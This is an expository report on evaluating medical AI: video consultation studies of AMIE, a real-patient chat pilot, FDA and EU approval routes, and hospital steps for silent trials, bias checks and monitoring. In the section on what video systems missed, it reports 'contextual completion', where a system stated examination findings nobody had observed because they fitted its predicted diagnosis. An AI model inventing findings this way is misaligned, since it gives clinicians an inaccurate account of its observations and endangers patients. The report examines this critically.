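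- The Planner keeps a summary of the symptoms, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a list of things still to do, such as asking when the chest pain began. It updates them at most once every ten seconds.
- The Perception agent studies a longer stretch of video and keeps a running list of what it has seen and heard.

Suppose the 67-year-old stops for breath in the middle of her first answer. The Talker will have lost that part of the video by the time it asks about her ankles, but it can still use the pause if the Perception agent recorded it.

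The Talker doesn't wait for the other two to finish. In simulated calls, this cut the average delay before a reply from 21.4 seconds, with the design Shah and colleagues had used, to 2.6 seconds, but it also means the Talker sometimes works from old notes. It also waits for the patient to stop speaking, so it can't interrupt someone who is doing an examination movement wrongly.

To see what each agent contributes, the developers built 500 short tests from acted clips and online videos. The Talker alone scored 42%. Adding the Perception agent raised the score to 58%, and adding the Planner raised it to 59%. The Planner mattered more in whole consultations with a simulated patient, where the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone 71%. But the simulation software described visible signs in words instead of showing video, so these consultations tested the system's questions and reasoning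 but not its ability to recognize signs visually.

### What sound and sight added

The table breaks down the overall scores, given earlier, from Nagda and colleagues' 100 scenarios. The points come from the gastritis case. Applying the same split of points to every case would reproduce the overall scores, so the gastritis case is probably typical.

| Part of the checklist | Points | AMIE, video | AMIE, typed | Doctors, video |
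|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 6 | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 4 | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 4 | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment | 4 | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 2 | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Overall | 20 | 83% | 75% | 68% |

Video raised AMIE's overall score by about 1.6 points out of 20. Observation and examination accounted for about four-fifths of that gain, or 4 × (0.74 − 0.41) = 1.3 points. Some of this was inevitable, because the checklist gives points for noticing signs like pallor, which nobody can see in a typed chat.

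A more useful test is whether seeing and hearing the patient improved decisions, and in these cases it hardly did. AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 91% of cases with video and 90% with typing, and its treatment scores were almost the same. Nagda and colleagues point out that the typed version had little room to improve, and that the patient's history alone is enough for most outpatient diagnoses. They also did not design the cases to make typed consultations fail, and a model doesn't need to see the patient if the actor tells it everything that matters.

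The actors preferred video to typing. They rated video 88% for ease and convenience, compared with 71% for typing, and felt better understood. One said it was easier to show a painful arm movement than to describe it. Some would rather type when discussing sensitive subjects or when on a crowded train.

### Which doctors the model has to beat

The doctors on video scored 47% for observation and examination, barely more than a system that couldn't see the patient. They tended to ask questions instead of having the actor move or press on part of the body, perhaps because they usually examine people in person. AMIE systematically asked for these actions and earned points for doing so even when they made no difference to the diagnosis. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often these examinations are worth the patient's effort.

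Shah and colleagues found the reverse a few months earlier. Their three physicians scored 73% on physical examination, and the AI system scored 51%. For spotting warning signs of serious illness, the physicians scored 87% and the AI system 67%. The two studies used different cases and checklists, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, the newer system's 74% for examination is close to the earlier physicians' 73%, which suggests that some of its lead comes from a weaker comparison group.

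The physicians in Shah and colleagues' study worked at two teaching hospitals. Those in the later study had an average of 4.5 years' experience after training. In the earlier study, the people playing the patients gave the scores, and they knew when they were talking to a doctor. In the later one, separate physicians graded the recordings without being told whether they were hearing a doctor or AMIE, but they must often have recognized AMIE by its synthetic voice.

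Two other conditions may have helped AMIE in the later study. Doctors had to keep their cameras off, since AMIE has no face, and this may have made it harder for them to build rapport. The actors still rated the doctors slightly higher than AMIE on rapport, though the difference could be chance. AMIE also wrote several drafts of its list of diagnoses after the call and combined them into a final one. Its first diagnosis was right in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. The correct diagnosis was among the first three in 98% of cases for AMIE and 90% for the doctors, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

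### What the video systems missed

In the short tests, the full system scored 3% on nystagmus (flickering eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on mood and facial expression. It did far better with large, steady signs, such as a swollen abdomen. A language model graded the tests, so the scores are better for comparing the system's strengths and weaknesses than as exact error rates. A tremor or flickering eyes can be the main clue to a neurological disease, and a model that misses them has to rely on the patient to mention them.

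The system sometimes detected poor sound but did not ask the patient to fix it. Nagda and colleagues compare this with a 2026 study by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, in which voice systems could identify distress or sarcasm when asked but often made decisions without taking it into account. A tester who only asks a model whether the patient sounds breathless could therefore overestimate how much the breathlessness will affect the model's advice.

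Shah and colleagues describe a more dangerous error, which they call contextual completion. Their system sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, because they fitted the diagnosis it was predicting. Some of these findings would have required a stethoscope. In a case of pancreatitis, it inferred without checking that the abdomen hurt when pressure was released. It also told one patient to follow its finger, although it has no fingers. Contextual completion resembles the mirages described in an earlier section, except that here the model receives a live picture and adds findings that the picture does not show.

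In the later study, evaluators judged that AMIE had avoided making things up in 93% of video consultations, the same rate as the doctors. That is reassuring if the evaluators caught every case, but an invented finding that fits the diagnosis is hard to catch. Shah and colleagues recommend making systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred.

### One hundred real patients

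Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live.

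The physicians watching the 100 chats never had to stop one, which is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 3.6%. They stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as a future one.

Three internists reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the visit to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it first in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and in its full list of up to seven in 90%. The 56% is far below the 90% that AMIE scored in typed consultations with actors, though the studies used different models and the real patients had no scripted diagnosis.

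Even these figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the diagnoses it was judged against were not fully independent of its output. No test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 patients, so the internists had to rely on a clinician's conclusion. Many of those clinicians had already read AMIE's list. In 57% of the surveys from those who had, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did at the visit. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these 52 patients than in the 46 with a confirming test, as one would expect if its suggestions had influenced some of the diagnoses.

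Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, attribute this to AMIE being unable to read the patients' records, examine them or see how ill they looked. They also note that the study had no control group, so it can't show whether the chats improved care.

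The 67-year-old would have been unlikely to take part, because the study accepted only patients the clinic judged not to need emergency care and required a laptop or desktop computer. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but participants tended to be younger. If she had taken part, AMIE would not have detected her pauses for breath, and it would have missed the water tablet unless it asked.

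Google is running a larger trial, a nationwide randomized study with the virtual care company Included Health. In *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) described it as ongoing in August 2026 and gave no results. They expect it to help them work out how to bring sound and video into care, which suggests that its patients are probably typing too.

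### Systems from other developers

Almost all of this evidence comes from Google, which funded all four studies in the table. Shah and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which scored 18% on physical examination and 20% on warning signs, but this was Google testing a competitor. GPT-Realtime can't take in continuous video, so it had to request single frames, and the version tested dated from August 2025.

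*Nature* published a study of a separate system, MIRA, in the same week as AMIE's disease-management study. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both systems performed at least as well as physicians and could help with several stages of care, from diagnosis to treatment decisions. Because a second team got a similar result, AMIE's success is less likely to depend on something specific to Google's methods.

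Other groups have also tested chatbots with real patients. Brodeur and colleagues cite one that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and made the consultations more efficient. They also describe Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, whose every reply a physician must rate within 15 minutes. Because these systems are also chatbots, the abilities that only the video systems have remain untested on patients.

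### What a script leaves out

Actors can limp or wince, but they can't produce a rash, swollen ankles or blue lips. Nagda and colleagues therefore left out skin disease and everything else actors couldn't portray, which removed many of the cases where a camera should help most. They also had trouble recruiting older actors, although severe heart and lung disease mostly affects older people. Shah and colleagues had junior doctors play the patients, and they probably followed examination instructions more precisely than most patients would.

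People also behave differently when the illness is their own. Real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had, and fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential. An actor with a script gives the same details to a chatbot as to a physician, but research by Reis and colleagues (2026), cited by Nagda and colleagues, found that people describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are talking to a chatbot.

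A script also makes the sources agree, because its writer starts from the diagnosis and chooses a history, gestures and a medicine list that all point to it. The woman with gastritis holds the part of her abdomen where gastritis hurts, takes a drug that causes the disease, and is told to wonder aloud whether the drug is to blame. Testing the script then removes stray contradictions. Shah and colleagues rehearsed their cases to eliminate unintended cues and make sure that a reasonable consultation could uncover the essential findings. This makes the exam fair, since a contradiction that one actor introduced by accident would make the case harder for only one of the competitors.

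Some contradictions arose anyway. In one video consultation, an actor who should have shown the right knee moved the left, and AMIE didn't notice. In Boston, two of the 114 patients who began a chat wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their record. The researchers removed both patients because one's concern was about pregnancy and the other's was about mental health, which the study excluded. Without the record, AMIE could not have known about the conflict.

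Nagda and colleagues suggest that video may be useful in such cases, for instance when a patient names one medicine while holding up the bottle of another. Testers could easily script this. The actor playing the 67-year-old would say she takes furosemide in both versions, but hold up furosemide in one and a different drug in the other. As in the swap tests of images and reports, comparing the model's responses to the two versions would show whether it uses the video. The checklist would need to give points for asking her about the bottle, and the doctors in the comparison should be tested on both versions too.

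## Approving a model and introducing it in a hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI. None was generative when a government spokesperson gave MedTech Dive that figure in the second half of 2026. A generative device produces new text or images, such as a draft radiology report. Hospitals can still buy many generative tools, such as ambient scribes, because developers mostly limit them to administrative work that device rules don't cover.

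In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on some decision-support software, which could help language models in radiology, according to Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. But software that analyses the image itself is still a medical device, so software that drafts reports from X-rays can't benefit from the change.

### Clearance and Breakthrough designation

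Companies announce two very different FDA decisions in similar language. One is clearance, which lets a company sell a device. Most AI devices got clearance through the 510(k) route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA must find such a device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale in intended use, technology and test performance.

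Breakthrough designation comes before authorization and does not allow a company to sell its device. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, it is for devices that would treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. The company gets more contact with FDA experts and priority review, but the device must still meet the usual standards. By the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and authorized 185 of those devices, about 15%. That share should rise, because some of the others were designated too recently to have finished the process.

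| Product | What it produces | FDA decision | On sale in the US on that basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Marks on the film, for four categories of finding | 510(k) clearance, September 2026 | Yes |
| Aidoc's First Read | Draft report text for chest X-rays | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 | No |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Draft reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 | No |

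DeepHealth built its chest X-ray tool on a foundation model, but the FDA cleared it only to detect four categories of finding. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists them as nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs, such as a pneumothorax. The tool would probably mark the 67-year-old's shadowing, but it would not write that the shadowing is new.

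First Read goes further by generating preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai's software also uses earlier images, earlier reports and the clinical history. The company says in the press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that the software is for investigational use only.

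The same press release reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49% (95% interval 43% to 54%). In an internal test on 14 kinds of urgent finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The company doesn't say how many false findings the drafts added, or how often radiologists would have accepted the correct ones. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that another designated product, Cognita Chest X-Ray, improved efficiency by 18% in preliminary data. That figure is much closer than the 49% to the 15.5% saving in Northwestern's live deployment.

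The FDA generally can't disclose a designation until it authorizes the device, so most announcements come from the companies. A buyer should ask for the clearance number and read the intended use that goes with it.

### Why open-ended output fits the rules poorly

A tester can evaluate DeepHealth's tool by counting missed findings and false alarms in each of its four categories. If an adequate estimate for each finding needs 62 films that show it (derived below), the four categories need about 250 films. A drafting model that could mention 150 findings would need over 9,000, not counting tests of whether it correctly reports side, severity or change since the last film. Models that question patients are even harder to test because patients can say anything.

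Generative AI-enabled medical devices can also give variable outputs and change as developers modify the model or its prompts, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A 510(k) decision, however, compares one device with one predecessor for a stated use.

AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition's complaint that companies often respond by cutting down their products for the US market and seeking clearance only for narrow tasks.

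In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem. It acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify, in which developers would first run benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for confirmation: tests on stored patient data, silent trials (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), standardized patients, clinicians' review of outputs, and prospective studies.

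The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the foundation model alone. That seems right, since an earlier section showed that rewording a question can change a model's answers. How much evidence it would require would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. A draft that a radiologist must sign would therefore count as less risky than the same text sent straight to a ward.

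The hardest question is whether regulators should accept more uncertainty before a model is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The paper also leaves open the question of sample sizes.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency expects. Comments closed on October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019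 and the main guidance years later.

### European rules and dates

The EU regulates these products through two laws, one of which, the Medical Device Regulation, already applies. It requires a company to have a CE mark for a stated purpose, and for most AI software an outside assessor called a notified body must agree. The CE-marked version of DeepHealth's tool, sold in Europe, analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

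The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. A table from Hogan Lovells, based on official guidance, lists device classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use generally are not, so a European hospital that built its own drafting model, as Northwestern did, might not have these duties even though the risks to patients would be the same.

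The high-risk duties for medical devices start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. That is a year later than first planned. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on a separate list, and the duties for it start on December 2, 2027.

The delay came from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27. Notified bodies will check compliance with the AI Act's requirements during the ordinary device assessment. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection, so a developer preparing now doesn't know the full list.

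The European Commission's *Article 26* will also require hospitals to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, manage the data they feed it and monitor how it works. They will have to keep logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions.

### What a hospital should do itself

A regulator's approval can't show that a model works with a particular hospital's scanners, record system and patients. The hospital has to test this itself and should write down its limits for acceptable performance before it sees any results. The limits below are suggestions.

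| Step | What to measure | What should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feeds | Inputs present when the model runs, and identifiers that disagree | Any data from the wrong patient reaching the model |
| 2. Silent trial | Missed findings, false alarms, serious errors, failed runs | Sensitivity that could plausibly be below 65%, or more serious errors than in radiologists' own reports |
| 3. Groups and scanners | The same errors by sex, age, ethnicity, language and machine | A clinically important gap that persists when more cases are added |
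| 4. Missing and conflicting inputs | Answers to blank images, wrong images and contradictory notes | Any confident draft without a valid image |
| 5. Staged release | Serious errors in signed reports, and time per film | More serious errors with drafts than without |
| 6. Monitoring | Changes in inputs, findings, edits and second readings | An unexplained shift, or a serious error that reached a patient's care |

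### Checking the data feeds

For every request, software should record which inputs arrived, when they arrived and which patient they belonged to. The hospital can do this before it switches the model on.

Timing is the easiest problem to miss. Stored records include results that arrived late, so a model tested on them almost always has the BNP result. In live use, the 67-year-old's X-ray might be ready in 20 minutes and her BNP result in an hour, so a model that drafts the report as soon as the X-ray appears would do so without the BNP. If BNP is present in 95% of stored cases but only 30% of live ones, the earlier tests mostly measured how the model performs with a result it will usually lack in practice.

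Staff can't check patient identity well enough by hand. If they check 400 requests and find no mix-ups, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% (the upper 95% limit is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ checks find no errors), which is ten times the 0.075% rate of misfiled X-rays cited in an earlier section. Software should therefore compare the name, date of birth and examination number on every request, and staff should check a sample to make sure the comparison works. Neither check will detect an X-ray taken of the wrong patient but labelled consistently.

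### Running the silent trial

The next step is a silent trial, in which the people treating the patients don't see the model's output. Published studies almost never include one, so a hospital should not expect the developer to have a result it can use.

The hospital should fix the model version, prompt and thresholds at the start, and include consecutive patients rather than choosing convenient ones. Radiologists then report as usual. A second radiologist, who doesn't know which opinion came from the model, reads every film on which the model and the report disagree. This radiologist also reads a random sample of the films on which they agree, because the hospital would otherwise never find the cases that both missed.

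Someone outside the treating team should also review urgent disagreements each day, since an alert might have prevented the two long delays during Northwestern's silent trial. The hospital needs a rule for when to tell the treating team what the model found.

The length of the trial depends on the rarest finding that matters. Suppose the hospital expects the model to detect 80% of pneumothoraxes and wants to know that figure to within 10 percentage points. The number of films with a pneumothorax it needs is

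$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.80\times 0.20}{0.10^2}\approx 62$$

Here $p$ is the expected sensitivity, $d$ is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. If 1 film in 200 shows a pneumothorax, the hospital needs about 12,400 films. At 150 chest films a day, that takes 12 weeks.

If the model then detects 50 of the 62, the interval runs from about 69% to 89%, and the model passes because the lower end is above the 65% limit. If it detects 47 or fewer, it fails. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail about one time in four, so a narrow failure is a reason to extend the trial before rejecting the model.

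The number of films needed depends heavily on how the finding is defined. Northwestern counted only unexpected pneumothoraxes that led to a call, and found 33 in 97,651 films. At that rate, 62 cases would take about 183,000 films, or more than three years at this hospital. It is more practical to measure sensitivity partly on stored films known to show a pneumothorax, and to use the live trial to measure false alarms, delays and failed runs, which can't be measured on those films.

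### Comparing patient groups and scanners

Vision-language models can perform well on average but poorly for some groups of patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested chest X-ray models on five datasets from around the world. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the models consistently underdiagnosed disease in groups such as women and Black patients. Underdiagnosis was even more common in Black women, so checking sex and race separately would have understated the problem. These were contrastive models, which match images to text, so the gaps may be different in newer systems that write reports.

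A hospital can't always guess which group a model will disadvantage. *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested two general vision-language models on glaucoma, using retinal images and notes from 10,000 patients. The models did better for Asian patients than for other racial groups, for men than for women, and for Spanish speakers than for speakers of other languages.

The text given to a model can lead it to treat patient groups differently even when the image is identical. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients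 about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. These models received no images, but a hospital can use the same method to test a multimodal model. The test needs no reference standard, because the right answer should usually stay the same when only an irrelevant detail about the patient changes.

Measuring differences in accuracy between patient groups is much harder. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, a hospital would need 124,000 films to collect 62 pneumothoraxes from that group. Even then, comparing 62 cases in each of two groups would reliably detect only gaps of about 22 percentage points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70%, the hospital needs about 290 cases in each group. Most hospitals will have to pool stored films with other hospitals or ask the developer for results by group.

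Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With 12 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 46%. A gap in one small group is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that group. But if the gap is 30 points in a serious condition, the hospital should withhold the model from those patients while it investigates.

Labels taken from radiologists' reports can also conceal a gap, if radiologists miss more disease in the same group as the model does.

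The hospital should do the same analysis for machines, with a separate row for portable X-rays because they come mostly from patients too ill to stand. If the model does worse on portable X-rays, the hospital should check whether the machine or the illness explains it, perhaps by comparing patients with similar illnesses who were imaged on different machines.

### Rules for missing and conflicting inputs

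Ordinary software should enforce as many of these rules as possible, since earlier sections showed that models often fail to flag a missing image or a contradiction.

| What happens | Rule |
|---|---|
| No readable image, or identifiers disagree | Block the draft and alert staff |
| No earlier film arrives | Block any statement about change |
| A blood result is still pending | Produce the draft, and list the missing result |
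| A note contradicts today's film | Describe the film, show the note with its date and author, and ask the radiologist to check |
| The film comes from an untested type of machine | Produce no draft until the hospital has tested it |

In the 67-year-old's case, the fourth rule would require "chest X-ray clear" to appear beside the date it was first written. The radiologist could then see within seconds that the statement was fourteen months old.

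The hospital should test the first rule by sending the whole system at least 100 requests without a valid image. Even if the system blocks all 100, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, so 1,000 automated requests would be better. The swap test described earlier can check the fourth rule if it is run with both accurate and contradictory notes.

### Releasing it in stages, and the risk of automation bias

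Once the drafts are visible to doctors, accuracy depends on how doctors use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, tested how explanations of AI advice affected physicians' accuracy in reading chest X-rays. They gave 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, advice that appeared to come from an AI system. When the system highlighted part of the image, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% if the advice was right and 23.6% if it was wrong. When it explained its advice using similar past images, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%. Highlighting therefore helped physicians when the advice was right but did not protect them from wrong advice.

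Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was incorrect, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Some of the drop could be because the mammograms with incorrect suggestions were harder to grade.

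A randomized trial avoids that objection, because both groups get the same cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either correct advice on six written cases or advice with errors in three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 21). If the whole effect came from the three flawed cases, accuracy in those fell by about 28 points. All the doctors had trained in using AI, so training alone is not enough to prevent automation bias.

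These were experiments with planted errors, and none used a drafted radiology report. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful because errors are rarer in daily work and it's harder to stay alert for them.

In an invented example, 1,000 films each show an important finding. Radiologists working alone miss the finding in 100 of them, and the model's drafts omit it in 150. When a draft includes the finding, radiologists miss it only 2% of the time, which is 17 of the remaining 850 films.

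| Share of the draft's omissions that radiologists catch | Total missed with drafts | Total missed without drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 | 100 |
| 45% | about 100 | 100 |
| 25% | about 130 | 100 |

The same model prevents 38 misses or causes 30, depending on how carefully radiologists check its drafts. A silent trial can't establish which will happen, because radiologists don't see the drafts during the trial.

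The hospital should start with one department and one kind of film. Software should choose at random which films get a draft report from the model, so that radiologists can't keep the drafts for easier films, as they could at Northwestern. Reviewers who don't know which reports began as drafts can then grade a sample of those written with drafts and a sample of those written without. Reliably detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 graded reports in each group, so a small pilot can rule out only a large increase.

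Two precautions seem worthwhile. In training sessions with stored films, the hospital can plant errors in draft reports and tell each radiologist how many they accepted. Radiologists can also record their own impression of a sample of live films before seeing the draft. This second precaution gives up some of the time the drafts save, so it probably makes sense only for films where missing a finding would be dangerous.

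If reports written with drafts are no worse than those without after the first stage, the hospital can add evening and night shifts, then other departments. Each addition brings different patients and more tired readers, so the hospital should continue the comparison at each step.

### Monitoring after release

Responsibility for monitoring is still unsettled. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but this doesn't always happen. A hospital should use the contract to assign this responsibility and to require notice before the vendor changes the model or any third-party model it is built on.

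A simple weekly chart of how often drafts mention a finding reveals many faults. Suppose 12% of drafts normally mention fluid around the lungs, and the hospital takes 1,050 chest films a week. Chance alone will rarely move the weekly figure outside the range of 9% to 15%. A week at 5% could mean that a software update changed the image format. If the hospital tracks 20 findings this way, it should expect a false alarm every four or five months, which is tolerable.

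A chart of how often the model reports each finding won't reveal that it has started reporting fluid in the wrong patients if the overall rate stays the same. To detect this, a radiologist has to read a random sample of films without seeing the model's drafts. Agreement between the drafts and the signed reports is a poor substitute, because radiologists produce the reports by editing the drafts. If they grow careless, they edit less and agreement rises. Withholding drafts from a random 5% of films would keep a comparison group that automation bias can't affect.

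*Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (TranSpread, 2026) summarises a review that recommends logging inputs, outputs, clinicians' edits, warnings and software versions, and revalidating after every update. With those logs, the hospital can work out whether an error came from the image, the notes or the model. To revalidate, it should keep a few hundred cases that the vendor has never received, including the blank images and contradictory notes from the fourth step, and run each new version on them before it goes live.

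A named person should be able to switch off the drafts the same day without asking the vendor, and radiologists need to be able to report at normal speed without the drafts. After a serious error or a failed rerun, the model should go back to running silently until the hospital has found the cause.
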